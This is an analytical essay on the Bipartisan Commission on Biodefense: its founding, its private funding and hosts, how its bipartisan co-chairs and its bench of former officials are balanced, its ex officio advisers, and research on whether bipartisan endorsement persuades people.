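# The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense: how its co-chairs, ex officio members, host and staff work, and whether AI risk policy could use the same design

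## What the Commission is and why it was set up

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense is a group of former senior US officials, Republicans and Democrats, who study how well the country protects itself against biological threats and press Congress and the White House to improve that protection. It started in 2014 as the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, took its present name in 2019, and has been an initiative of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, since September 2025. Private donors pay for it. No law created it, no office-holder appoints its members, and no part of the government has to respond to its recommendations. It published its main report, the National Blueprint for Biodefense, in 2015 with 33 recommendations, and a new version in 2024 with 36. The Atlantic Council describes it as the only body of former high-level policymakers from both parties that does this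 work. In April 2026, the Commission met for a day at the University of Michigan to discuss pandemic readiness, research security and vaccine supply chains, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *National biodefense leaders call for coordination and stable public health support* (2026).

### What biodefense covers

Biodefense means preventing, detecting, responding to and recovering from biological harm, whether from an attack, a laboratory accident or a natural outbreak. By the time the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense first met, the United States had seen an example or near miss of each. The panel's report, *A National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2015), recalls the anthrax attacks of 2001, which used material from an Army laboratory. It also recalls the discovery in 2014 of decades-old vials of smallpox virus that earlier searches had missed, in a government freezer in Bethesda,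 Maryland, and the arrival of Ebola that same year. Policymakers group these dangers together partly because they look alike in the first days. Early symptoms such as fever and muscle ache fit many ordinary illnesses, and doctors need a test for the particular germ before they can know what they are treating, let alone where it came from.

An outbreak can involve people, livestock, wildlife, a crime scene and a foreign weapons program all at once, and in Washington each of these belongs to a different office. For example, the Department of Homeland Security runs BioWatch, a network of air samplers in a few dozen cities, but state and local laboratories test the samples, and federal agencies often disagree about what to do with the results. The Study Panel counted as many as a dozen federal departments and agencies with a part in biodefense, more than fifty political appointees responsible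 for some of the work, and about two dozen congressional committees with authority to oversee it. (The number of agencies depends on the definition; one budget analysis that the panel cited found nine.) Federal spending came to about $6 billion a year, but no single budget showed the total. The panel's co-chair Joe Lieberman told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, which he had once led, that "nobody is driving this bus" and that the panel had to get the spending figure from researchers at the University of Pittsburgh (*Assessing the State of Our Nation's Biodefense*, 2016).

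Anyone who wants to change the whole arrangement therefore has to persuade many offices and committees, which is a large part of the case for a body whose members already know people in many of them.

### Private and statutory commissions

When no single committee is responsible for a problem, Congress often creates a temporary commission by law. *Congressional Commissions* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) counts 174 such bodies since 1989. It includes a body only if Congress established it, it was temporary, its role was to advise or commemorate, members of Congress helped choose its members, and it reported to Congress. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense shares only the advisory role. The table compares it with a typical statutory commission.

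| | Statutory commission | Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who appoints members | Usually congressional leaders of both parties, sometimes with the president | The Commission itself |
| Who pays | The public, through Congress | Foundations, companies and other private donors |
| Powers | Hearings, contracts and information from agencies; occasionally subpoenas | None in law; it can invite witnesses and ask for information |
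| Who receives the report | Congress, and in most cases the president too, by a legal deadline | Anyone the Commission can interest, whenever it is ready |
| When it ends | On a date that the law sets | When its members stop or its money runs out |

Some bodies fall between private and statutory commissions. The US Institute of Peace, for example, set up the Iraq Study Group, and Congress then appropriated money for it and informally arranged the choice of its chairs. Most statutory commissions can only make recommendations, but Congress can give one power that no private commission could have. For several rounds of military base closures, Congress agreed in advance that a commission's list would take effect once the president approved it, unless Congress passed a resolution rejecting the whole list.

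The Study Panel had less access to information and fewer staff than a statutory commission can have. Laws that create statutory commissions commonly let them obtain information from government agencies, as the Congressional Research Service's *Information Access for Congressional Advisory Commissions* explains. The panel had no such legal right. It wrote in its account of its methods that it had reviewed no classified material, although according to an endnote in the 2015 Blueprint, classified intelligence had informed its discussion of the threat. The endnote may refer to what members and advisers had learned in earlier jobs. The 9/11 Commission, which was created by law, had 80 full-time paid employees, while the panel's first report lists two co-directors, a staff assistant and an intern, besides the founding staff director. The panel also had no money for site visits.

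In exchange, a private commission can choose its own subject and change its mind. The Study Panel announced a study of biological and large-scale chemical incidents, then dropped the chemical half because its members came to see the biological danger as the more immediate threat to life. A statutory commission would have had to keep to the mandate Congress wrote. The Congressional Research Service notes that critics accuse legislators of creating statutory commissions to avoid blame for hard decisions. That criticism doesn't apply to the Study Panel, because nobody in Congress had asked for it.

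But that also meant nobody in Congress was waiting for its report. Legislators can ignore a statutory commission too, and often do, but at least some of them voted to create it and chose its members. Tom Ridge, the other co-chair and the first secretary of homeland security, said at the Senate hearing, "We are looking for bipartisan champions." A private commission has to recruit its own sponsors, and its claim to speak to both parties depends almost entirely on who its members are.

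### The founding in 2014

The 2015 Blueprint credits the idea for the panel to Robert Kadlec, a physician and retired Air Force colonel who had run biodefense policy on the White House Homeland Security Council, which advised the president on domestic security. It also lists him as the panel's founding staff director. Congressional aides had encouraged the project from the beginning. The Hudson Institute agreed to host it jointly with the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, which took part through its Inter-University Center for Terrorism Studies.

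When the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense (2014) announced its first meeting, it said it was convening partly because the response to the Ebola epidemic had been inadequate, and partly to apply the lessons of a natural outbreak to deliberate attacks. The co-chairs later explained this criticism to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. Ridge remembered seeing Ebola on a list of worrying pathogens in 2001, within weeks of joining the White House. The Department of Homeland Security had formally classed the virus as a threat for nearly a decade. Yet Lieberman told the senators that when the outbreak came, the country had no rapid test, vaccine or treatment available, and federal agencies had failed to give hospitals basic guidance even after ten months of warning.

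Leadership was also in dispute. A 2006 law had made an assistant secretary at the Department of Health and Human Services responsible for coordinating preparedness for biological events and the response to them, but in 2014 President Obama appointed a separate Ebola coordinator. The Study Panel saw this as part of a pattern in which the White House improvised a leader during each crisis and let the arrangement lapse afterward.

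The Commission's stated aim was to break that pattern. At the first meeting, on 4 December 2014, Lieberman asked whether the federal government could act before a crisis or had to wait until after one. Ridge said, "I don't want to wait for a biological 9/11." He wanted recommendations that policymakers could use at once.

The panel held four day-long public meetings, all at the Hudson Institute in Washington:

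- 4 December 2014, on awareness of the threat
- 14 January 2015, on prevention and protection
- 12 March 2015, on surveillance and detection
- 1 April 2015, on response and recovery

These subjects were the four pillars of Homeland Security Presidential Directive 10, President George W. Bush's 2004 biodefense policy. The choice made some political sense because the panel could test the government's performance against the government's own framework, without first having to persuade anyone of what biodefense should include. Outside groups, including New York City's health department and Texas A&M University's health science center, held four more workshops and brought their findings to the March meeting.

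The panel also presented itself as a successor to two earlier commissions. The Hudson Institute (2014) named both in its announcement, and the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense named them on its original mission page. One was the 9/11 Commission, which Congress created in 2002 and which reported in 2004. The other was the Commission on the Prevention of Weapons of Mass Destruction Proliferation and Terrorism, which Congress created in 2007. It is usually called the WMD Commission or, after the two former senators who led it, Graham-Talent. Its 2008 report concluded that the government gave the biological threat too low a priority. Jim Talent and his commission's former executive director both spoke at the Study Panel's first meeting.

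The 9/11 Commission was a more flattering model for the Study Panel. Senator Tom Carper, the senior Democrat at the 2015 hearing, said from memory that Congress had approved perhaps 80 or 90 percent of its recommendations. But the 9/11 Commission had a legal mandate and followed an attack that every voter remembered, while the Study Panel was a private body that wanted similar results before any such attack.

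### From one report to a standing body

The launch announcements described a temporary project. The panel would hold its meetings and publish its findings in spring 2015, and the Hudson Institute wrote that the work would "culminate in a study." The report came out on 28 October 2015, about half a year late, and by then the panel planned to continue its work. In the preface, the panel wrote that it had taken on the task "without a commission from Congress or the President" and promised to keep monitoring what the government did about biodefense.

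The history they had reviewed gave them a reason to continue after their report, because a commission that has closed cannot object when a reform is neglected. Ridge told the senators that four studies and commissions had dealt with the subject at least in part since 2001, and that not much had changed. The 2015 Blueprint gives the example of the White House coordinator for weapons of mass destruction, a post Congress created in 2007 in the law that carried out recommendations of the 9/11 Commission. President Bush never filled the post. President Obama did, but without the Senate confirmation that the law required, and his first coordinator concentrated on nuclear weapons. By October 2015 the post was vacant.

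The Study Panel began following up on its report the day it came out. Lieberman and Ridge testified in the Senate that afternoon and before a House committee the next week. Carper told them at the Senate hearing that he would raise the report with Vice President Joe Biden, whom the panel wanted to put in charge of biodefense. Seven weeks later, Biden met the two co-chairs with Carper and the committee's Republican chairman, Ron Johnson. A list of activities from the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense (2019), covering the period to spring 2016, records that meeting, a follow-up between White House and panel staff in January, and several House hearings in February. The list is promotional, and it counts some government actions as the panel's "impact" without showing that the panel caused them. It is better evidence of how the members and staff spent their time, and they increasingly spent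 it lobbying for a finished report.

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker concerned with catastrophic risks, gave $300,000 in April 2015 for the panel's initial activities and $1.3 million more in August 2016 so that the panel could continue. *Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense* (2016), the grant notice from Open Philanthropy's partner foundation Good Ventures, records that the funder was pleased with the progress made in 2015. In a statement carried by HSToday, a homeland security news site, Ridge said the 2016 grant would let the panel push its recommendations forward and try to put them into action. In 2018 Open Philanthropy made a further two-year grant for public meetings, new reports and outreach to Congress and the executive branch.

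The Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense became the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense in September 2019, keeping the same leaders and program. "We do not simply study the problem," its executive director, Asha George, said in the announcement, *Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense is now the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense* (2019). She spoke of a "self-imposed mandate" and compared the group's urgency with that of congressional commissions. The new name makes it easier to mistake the group for one of those commissions, although it has called itself "privately funded" in the first line of its mission statement. In a job advertisement posted after the pandemic began in 2020, the Commission reported more than 20 public meetings, six reports and a staff of four. The 2024 Blueprint was its fourteenth report.

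### The working parts

A standing body needs people who will lend it their names, people who know the science, and someone to do the work between meetings. The Commission divides these jobs as follows:

- The two chairs, from opposite parties, speak for the Commission and get it a hearing on both sides of Congress.
- The commissioners, mostly former elected officials and political appointees, question witnesses and put their names to the recommendations.
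- The ex officio members attend meetings and supply expert knowledge. The term ordinarily describes someone who holds a seat because of another post; here it means an adviser who is not a commissioner.
- The host institution provides a home, administration and some of its own reputation. It may also act as fiscal sponsor, a tax-exempt organization that legally receives and manages the money.
- The donors pay for the work and, ideally, leave the conclusions alone.
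- The staff find the witnesses, do the research, draft the reports and go back to Congress and the agencies after publication.

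## Two chairs and a balanced bench of former officials

Joe Lieberman and Tom Ridge came to the Study Panel from different parties and different careers. Lieberman spent 24 years in the Senate and chaired its homeland security committee for six of them. Ridge served six terms in the House and then governed Pennsylvania until President George W. Bush appointed him to a White House post after the September 2001 attacks. Ridge later became the first head of the Department of Homeland Security, which Lieberman had pushed Congress to create.

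### How the pairing works

A member of Congress who receives a report on biodefense usually can't judge the science and has little time to try, but can more easily see who signed it. A familiar name from the member's own party suggests that the proposal isn't a trap, and one from the other party suggests that it might attract enough votes to be worth pursuing. The Commission hopes to gain cross-party credibility, which means that politicians and staff in both parties are ready to treat a source as honest and competent. Ridge put this in loftier terms when a Republican and a Democrat joined the Commission together in 2021. In a statement carried by HSToday, he said the bipartisan work behind the recommendations underscored that preparing for a biological incident "is not a Republican or a Democrat issue."

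Pairing the chairs probably also affects what the Commission recommends. If either chair publicly disowned a proposal, the Commission could hardly call it bipartisan, so the staff have a reason to soften or drop anything that one chair couldn't defend to his or her party. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Promote the Antidote* (2026), a report on toxins, lists the commissioners' names but no votes or dissents.

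In public, the chairs usually speak as a pair. The activity list from the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense records two opinion articles that Lieberman and Ridge signed together in 2015, one in *Roll Call*, a newspaper that covers Congress, and one in *The Philadelphia Inquirer*, in Ridge's home state. On the day the 2015 Blueprint came out, Ridge gave an interview to Fox News and Lieberman gave one to Newsmax. Both channels have mostly conservative audiences, so the chairs weren't simply dividing the public between them. The practice has continued since Lieberman died in 2024. When the Commission made artificial intelligence a priority in its technology program in 2026, both current chairs commented. HSToday's *Biodefense Commission Adds AI as New Technology Priority in Preparedness Effort* reports that Donna Shalala warned that AI could help attackers before it helped defenders, and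 that Ridge said the federal government was not equipped for such rapid change.

The chairs' names also help to raise money. *Breakfast Meeting at the Army Navy Club* (Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, 2014) invited guests to a fundraiser in Washington on 17 November 2014, about two weeks before the panel's first public meeting. Guests would hear Ridge's vision for the panel and how its recommendations could influence the next Congress and administration.

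### Who sits on the bench

The Commission rarely prints party labels, and while some reports give the commissioners' past offices, others give only their names. The table below therefore uses the members' careers to count the parties at four dates. It counts elected officials under the party they represented, and appointees under the party of the president they first served in a senior political post. The names come from the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense's founding announcement, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *The National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2024) and the 2026 toxins report. For September 2025, the table adds the two people who had joined since the 2024 Blueprint and removes Lieberman, which gives nine commissioners, the number the Atlantic Council (2025) announced when it became the host.

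| Date | Democratic side | Republican side | Balance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2014 | Joe Lieberman (chair), Tom Daschle, Donna Shalala | Tom Ridge (chair), Jim Greenwood, Ken Wainstein | 3–3 |
| May 2024 | Joe Lieberman (still listed as chair after his death), Tom Daschle, Margaret Hamburg, Donna Shalala | Tom Ridge (chair), Susan Brooks, Jim Greenwood, Fred Upton | 4–4 as printed; 3–4 among the living |
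| September 2025 | Donna Shalala (chair), Tom Daschle, Anna Eshoo, Margaret Hamburg | Tom Ridge (chair), Susan Brooks, Jim Greenwood, Fred Upton, Ken Wainstein | 4–5 |
| May 2026 | Donna Shalala (chair), Tom Daschle, Anna Eshoo, Margaret Hamburg, Raj Panjabi | Tom Ridge (chair), Susan Brooks, Jim Greenwood, Fred Upton, Ken Wainstein | 5–5 |

Three of these labels are open to argument. Lieberman was the Democratic candidate for vice president in 2000, but he lost Connecticut's Democratic Senate primary in 2006 and kept his seat by running as an independent. He continued to sit with the Democrats in the Senate but endorsed the Republican John McCain for president in 2008. Strictly, then, the Study Panel began with three Republicans, two Democrats and an independent. Lieberman co-chaired the panel for its first nine years and was supposed to reassure Democrats, but many of them had stopped trusting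 him.

Wainstein's party affiliation is harder to determine. According to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *The Honorable Ken Wainstein*, he began his career as a federal prosecutor in 1989, went on to posts at the FBI and the Justice Department, and became President Bush's homeland security adviser in 2008. From June 2022 to January 2025 he served President Biden as an under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security. The table lists him as a Republican because he served Bush. If he is counted for neither party, the bench had four members from each party in September 2025 and more Democrats than Republicans by May 2026.

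Panjabi's party label is based only on his work in the Biden White House. He was an ex officio member of the Commission before becoming a commissioner in February 2026, and the Atlantic Council's announcement of his promotion (2026) does not mention his party.

### How the Commission replaces people

The first vacancy came when Shalala, President Clinton's former health secretary, won a House seat in Florida in November 2018. The Study Panel replaced her with another Democratic appointee, President Obama's former homeland security adviser Lisa Monaco, so the count stayed at 3–3. In the announcement carried by HSToday, Lieberman emphasized Monaco's work on terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemics. Shalala said Monaco would help the panel remain a "relevant, necessary, bipartisan voice."

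Shalala left Congress after one term and rejoined the commission in February 2021. The announcement of her return listed both her and Monaco as members (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, 2021), which gave Democrats a majority for a few weeks. The next month's report, *Biodefense in Crisis* (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, 2021), no longer listed Monaco, and the commissioners were again the six founding members.

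The Commission then added Susan Brooks, a Republican who had just left the House, and Margaret Hamburg, a Democrat who had led the Food and Drug Administration under Obama. It announced both appointments together and gave each member's party. The following February, Asha George, the executive director, began her testimony to a Senate committee by naming all eight commissioners, four on each side (George, 2022).

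After Wainstein left for the Biden administration in June 2022, Democrats had a 4–3 majority until early 2023. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2023) said that Fred Upton, whom it called a "former Michigan Republican Congressman," filled Wainstein's vacancy. This is the closest the Commission has come to saying publicly that a Republican's seat goes to a Republican.

Lieberman died suddenly in March 2024, and within a month the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2024) announced that Shalala would succeed him as co-chair. Ridge said he was sure that Lieberman would have approved. In the announcement, the Commission did not explain how it had chosen her. Shalala was an easy choice in some ways, because she was a founding member and her party affiliation was clear. Like Ridge, she had served in both the House and a president's cabinet.

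But the Commission was much slower to replace Lieberman as a member. His death left three Democrats and four Republicans. Wainstein joined next, in March 2025, which widened the gap to 3–5. In the announcement (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, 2025), Shalala said that the members took the word "bipartisan" in their name very seriously and that Wainstein embodied it. Anna Eshoo, a Democrat who had represented part of Silicon Valley for three decades, narrowed the gap to 4–5 in September 2025. Panjabi closed it in February 2026.

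If Wainstein is counted as a Republican, as he usually is, the bench was therefore out of balance for more than 22 months. The Commission could have waited to bring him back until it found a Democrat to join with him, as it did with Brooks and Hamburg. It seems to follow a strong custom of balance for the two chairs and a looser one for everyone else, rather than a strict rule.

The commission does not appear to have published any rule for selecting its members. The invitation of November 2014 called the panel bipartisan and named its chairs, but did not say who would choose the other members. The Atlantic Council's *About the commission* gives no quota, length of term or procedure for appointments. An outsider can't check whether the members vote on new colleagues, or whether the host or the donors have a say. A custom is easier to bend than a written rule when a good candidate turns up,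 but it leaves a suspicious member of Congress with only the list of names to rely on.

### Pairs at the witness table

The Study Panel used the pairing most deliberately in the months after its first report. When Ridge and Lieberman testified before the House Committee on Homeland Security on 3 November 2015, they submitted a joint prepared statement. They wrote that "the last three Presidents" had appointed special assistants or czars who lacked the authority to do the job. Those presidents were Clinton, Bush and Obama, so Ridge and Lieberman were criticizing both parties, and Ridge had worked for Bush.

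In the discussion that followed, legislators could hear the same complaint about divided congressional oversight from a former secretary who had dealt with it and a former senator who had tried to fix it. The committee wanted other House committees to give up some of their authority over homeland security. Ridge said that as secretary he had answered to 108 committees and subcommittees and had spent more time in Congress than the secretary of defense, who had two wars to run. Lieberman recalled that he and the Republican senator Susan Collins had reorganized the executive branch after the 9/11 Commission's report but had run into trouble when they tried to do the same to Congress.

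The transcript, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Defending Against Bioterrorism* (2016), also gives a fair idea of what this approach could and could not achieve. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman, praised the two men for having "worked very well together in a bipartisan way" and said that the committee must take their recommendations very seriously. Yet he preferred to have a special assistant to the president lead biodefense, and wanted to hear why the vice president would be better. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat, had a more practical doubt. He said that Congress would need to oversee whoever ran biodefense, and that he had yet to see a vice president come to testify. Another witness, Leonard Cole of Rutgers New Jersey Medical School, noted that the plan assumed a vice president who understood biodefense and had time for it.

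Pairing a Republican and a Democrat as chairs won the report a respectful hearing from both parties, but leaders of both parties questioned its main proposal. Their objections were not partisan and would have been just as valid for a report by two Democrats or two Republicans.

Three months later, the panel sent a different pair to the oversight subcommittee of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. In *Statement for the Record*, Shalala (2016) told the subcommittee that she and Greenwood, a Republican, were there on behalf of their co-chairs. Shalala, a former health secretary, used part of her statement to discuss hospitals and pharmacies. Greenwood had once chaired the same subcommittee, so the choice of witnesses did more than balance the parties. He also had a professional interest in the subject. The biotechnology trade association BIO (2014) identified him as its president when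 it welcomed the panel's launch.

The panel did not always follow this pattern. At a House Armed Services subcommittee hearing on 3 February 2016, its witnesses were Wainstein and Gerald Parker, an ex officio member, with no Democratic commissioner. Either the panel thought knowledge of defense mattered more on that occasion, or nobody else was available.

In several later hearings, George testified for the Commission, and the pairing appeared only in a paragraph near the start of her statement. George (2019) named the two chairs and the four other commissioners, and reminded the committee that she had once worked on its staff. George (2023) told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that Upton was one of its longtime leaders and that Greenwood had chaired the subcommittee she was addressing. Having George testify takes much less of the commissioners' time than testifying themselves, but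 it gives legislators no chance to ask a former colleague publicly whether he really believes what the report recommends.

### Whether bipartisan endorsement persuades people

The Commission's members say that the arrangement works. HSToday reported that Shalala, on leaving for Congress, admitted she had at first been unsure how much a group of former officials could achieve. She said the White House's 2018 National Biodefense Strategy had helped to change her mind, but she was praising her own panel in a press release. Experiments on party endorsements provide more independent evidence, although most of them concern voters.

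In a survey experiment reported in *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion* (2014), Toby Bolsen, James Druckman and Fay Lomax Cook varied what people learned about which politicians supported an energy law. They were studying partisan motivated reasoning, the habit of interpreting information to fit one's party loyalty. This habit can lead people to support a policy they would otherwise oppose because their own party endorses it. They found that the habit weakened when they explicitly encouraged people to form an accurate opinion, and when people learned that some politicians from each party supported the law. A message that the two parties had reached a consensus did not have the same effect.

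One possible explanation is that voters can still follow their party when the whole party supports something. If the party is divided, they can't rely on its position and have to pay more attention to the policy. The Commission is more like the cross-partisan case than the consensus one, because Ridge and Shalala can sign a report together but neither can commit a party to it.

In a larger study on a subject much closer to biodefense, Alexandra Flores, Jennifer Cole and colleagues asked 12,955 people in seven countries, including the United States, about policies for managing COVID-19. In *Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies across countries* (2022), they reported that liberals and conservatives both preferred a policy from their own side's politicians to the same policy from the other side's. Policies from bipartisan coalitions won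 broader support, and a follow-up experiment with Americans, about sending vaccines abroad, produced similar results. Policies from nonpartisan experts also won broader support. If the Commission's only aim were to reassure the public, a panel of scientists might do as well as a panel of former politicians, and it would be simpler to assemble.

Other experiments suggest that much of an endorsement's effect comes from having a messenger from one's own party. *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans* (Sophia Pink, James Chu and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,480 Republicans who had not had a COVID-19 vaccine. Those who saw Republican politicians endorse vaccination reported intentions to get vaccinated that were 7 percent higher than among those who saw Democrats endorse it, and 5.7 percent higher than in a neutral comparison group. The Democratic endorsement also made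 Republicans less willing to encourage others to get vaccinated. These effects are modest, and the messengers included Donald Trump, who was then out of office but still the most influential person in his party. A former cabinet secretary whom few voters would recognize might have much less effect, or none.

The closest test of a speaker like a commissioner may be a field experiment on climate change. *Shifting Republican views on climate change through targeted advertising* (2021), by Matthew Goldberg, Abel Gustafson and colleagues, evaluated a month of online videos in two competitive congressional districts, using surveys of 1,600 people. The speakers included Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman from South Carolina who had lost a primary after calling for climate action. The campaign raised Republicans' understanding that climate change is real, human-caused and harmful by several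 percentage points. Inglis was one of several speakers, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of a former official.

All four studies measured the opinions of ordinary citizens. The Commission tries to persuade a few hundred legislators, their staff and executive branch officials, who know far more than the average voter about who is behind a proposal and what that person wants. They may not need Ridge's name to tell them where their party stands. But legislators are busy and have to rely on other people's judgment for most votes. *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* (Adam Zelizer, 2019) reports two field experiments in a state legislature, in which briefing some legislators also influenced the positions of colleagues who weren't briefed. This fits the idea that politicians take cues from people they know, but it doesn't show that they would take cues from people who have retired, or that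 a cue from two parties works better than a cue from one.

A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could send congressional offices the same biodefense proposal under the names of two Republicans, two Democrats, one of each, or a group of scientists, and compare how many offices agreed to a meeting. The existing experiments make it plausible that pairing a Republican with a Democrat prevents an immediate partisan reaction among voters, but they provide very little evidence about whether it gets a bill passed.

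### Old parties and old friends

The main objection to this design is that former officials represent their parties as they once were. The rosters support this, particularly on the Republican side. In May 2026, more than a year into President Trump's second term, none of the five Republicans had served in either Trump administration, and none had worked in the executive branch for a Republican president since Bush. Greenwood had left the House and Daschle, a Democrat, had left the Senate in January 2005.

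Some of the Republicans had also broken openly with the party's leader. Ridge wrote in *The Philadelphia Inquirer* in September 2020 that he would vote for Biden. Upton was one of ten House Republicans who voted to impeach Trump in January 2021. *Fred Upton*, a biography from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease research center, says that he was a vice-chair of the Problem Solvers Caucus, a group of House members from both parties, and remains active in No Labels, a centrist organization that Lieberman helped to lead. These are good qualifications for negotiating with Democrats, but they may not reassure Republicans who owe their seats to Trump's supporters and who might see the Commission as an alliance between Democrats and the Republicans whom the party left behind.

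The Commission's subject protects it somewhat from partisan conflict, because few voters choose a party for its views on air samplers or vaccine stockpiles. It probably has less protection on questions that the pandemic made partisan, such as vaccine requirements and the powers of health agencies.

Defenders of the design can answer that former officials keep their relationships, and the evidence for this is better than for most claims about the Commission. According to the announcement of Eshoo's appointment (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, 2025), she had worked with Upton on the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which aimed to speed up the development of new treatments, and on authorizing a new federal agency for high-risk health research. She and Brooks had led the 2019 renewal of the main law on preparing for pandemics and other health emergencies. Eshoo had therefore already passed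 laws with both colleagues across party lines before she joined the Commission.

All three had also used the Study Panel's work while in Congress. In January 2016, Brooks and Eshoo cited the panel in a letter asking colleagues to support a bill on responses to health emergencies. Brooks met Wainstein the next month to discuss possible legislation, and in March Upton, who then chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee, cited the panel in an article about the Zika virus. Upton joined the Commission about a month after leaving Congress and Eshoo about eight months after, so their contacts there were still current. The drawback of recruiting people who already liked the panel's work is that they are less likely to notice its flaws or to know how to persuade a colleague who dislikes it.

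The commissioners' contacts are also concentrated in the House. Seven of the ten commissioners in May 2026 had served there, and four of those seven had sat on the Energy and Commerce Committee. Since Lieberman's death, Daschle has been the only former senator on the Commission, and he left the Senate more than twenty years ago. A biodefense bill has to pass both chambers, so the Commission would gain more from a recently retired senator of either party than from another former House member.

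The other reply is that former officials have no election to fight. In *Rejecting Compromise* (2020), Sarah Anderson, Daniel Butler and Laurel Harbridge-Yong used surveys of legislators to study why politicians reject deals that would give them part of what they want, and found that fear of punishment by primary voters was an important reason. Ridge and Lieberman no longer had to worry about that when they told a roomful of representatives that Congress should reduce the number of committees overseeing homeland security. Ridge acknowledged that it was hard for a committee chairman to give up authority, but he could recommend it because he had no authority left to lose. The people who had to accept the recommendation, however, still risked losing authority and being punished by primary voters.

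Some commissioners leave for government jobs, as Monaco and Wainstein both did. Shalala led the work on a Study Panel report about state and local preparedness, published in October 2018, a few weeks before Miami voters elected her to Congress. Her two years in the House gave the Commission a sympathetic legislator, and in May 2020 she appeared before her former fellow commissioners as a witness on how Congress should respond to the pandemic.

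## Ex officio members

None of the six founding commissioners was a physician or a biologist. For technical knowledge, the Study Panel relied on its staff, its witnesses and a second group of members, whom it called ex officio. The name is slightly misleading, because "ex officio" is Latin for "by virtue of office," and such members ordinarily give up the seat when they leave the job that gave it to them. The National Biodefense Science Board, which advises the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), works this way. The *NBSB Membership Roster* (2022), from ASPR, the HHS office responsible for emergency preparedness, lists the board's voting members separately from its ex officio members, who represent agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It lists the Department of Veterans Affairs without a name, since the seat exists even when it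 is vacant.

The Commission's ex officio members are outside experts who don't represent a government agency, and they can keep their seats when they change jobs. For example, the Commission's *Rachel Levinson, MA* describes Levinson's post at Arizona State University in the past tense, but she was still a member in May 2026.

When Open Philanthropy explained its first grant, it said only that ex officio members attended meetings and lent expertise. The Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, in its account of its methods, described a somewhat larger role in which they heard the same briefings as the commissioners, reviewed the staff's analysis of each meeting, and helped identify problems and solutions. The commissioners still issued the recommendations in their own names.

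The ex officio members probably received little or no pay. According to Open Philanthropy, the panel budgeted $196,000 for honoraria, at roughly $8,000 to $10,000 per person per event. Paying six commissioners for four meetings would have cost at least $192,000, leaving at most $4,000 for the seven ex officio members.

### The original seven

The panel named no ex officio members when it announced its first meeting in December 2014, and it seems to have recruited at least some of them after its work had begun. On 27 January 2015, after the second meeting, Texas A&M's health news site reported that Gerald Parker had recently been appointed (Vital Record's *Parker appointed to Blue Ribbon Panel on Biodefense* (2015)). By October, the 2015 Blueprint listed seven ex officio members.

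The table lists their posts around that time. Its sources are the Blueprint's lists of speakers and donors, the Texas A&M notice, the Commission's biographies and the Hudson Institute's *Groundbreaking study examines national biodefense vulnerabilities*, which announced the report.

| Member | Post in 2014–15 | Field | Employer's tie to the panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yonah Alexander | Director, Inter-University Center for Terrorism Studies | Terrorism | Institutional sponsor |
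| William Karesh | Executive vice president for health and policy, EcoHealth Alliance | Animal and wildlife health | None listed |
| Rachel Levinson | Arizona State University's Washington office (her biography gives no dates) | Science policy | None listed |
| Lewis Libby | Senior vice president, Hudson Institute | Law and defense policy | Institutional sponsor |
| Gerald Parker | Vice president for public health preparedness and response, Texas A&M Health Science Center | Military medicine and emergency preparedness | Donor and workshop host |
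| George Poste | Director, Complex Adaptive Systems Institute, Arizona State University | Veterinary science and complex systems | None listed |
| Tevi Troy | Adjunct fellow, Hudson Institute | Health and domestic policy | Institutional sponsor |

Three of the seven therefore came from the two institutions that sponsored the panel, and a fourth worked for a university that gave it money. The panel did not call these sponsors' seats, and the people who held them had relevant experience. Libby had led Pentagon efforts to reduce the danger from biological and chemical weapons in the first Gulf War, according to the Hudson Institute. Troy had been deputy secretary of HHS. Alexander had spent more than forty years teaching and running institutes on terrorism, according to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Yonah Alexander, PhD*. An outsider can't tell how much their employers' sponsorship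 influenced their selection. If sponsorship mattered, Libby and Alexander were the panel's closest equivalent to ex officio members in the ordinary sense.

### What a second tier is good for

The most obvious benefit of ex officio members is knowledge that the commissioners lacked. Parker had commanded the Army's main laboratory for research on dangerous infectious diseases, then held senior preparedness posts at HHS and the Defense Department. Levinson had been assistant director for life sciences in the White House science office. Both later chaired the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal advisory committee, according to Levinson's biography and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Gerald W. Parker, Jr., DVM, PhD*. The panel had wanted Congress to put this board in charge of reviewing the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens.

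The advisers may also have influenced what the panel focused on. Karesh, Parker and Poste all had veterinary degrees, and in 2015 the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense went beyond the Bush administration's framework to argue for more attention to animal health. Its recommendations included a national system for reporting animal diseases. But Ellen Carlin, one of the two staff directors, was also a veterinarian, so the idea could have come from her instead.

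Some ex officio members were witnesses as well as advisers. Poste spoke at the first public meeting, and three others spoke at the third, on 12 March 2015. Karesh gave the lunchtime address on diseases that pass between animals and people, Alexander joined a session on law enforcement and lone attackers, and Parker reported on a workshop that Texas A&M had held. Parker later testified to a House subcommittee for the panel. Using the same people in several roles saved time and money for a panel with a tiny staff. It also meant that advisers reviewed the staff's analysis of meetings at which they had spoken, and someone who had not taken part might have been more critical.

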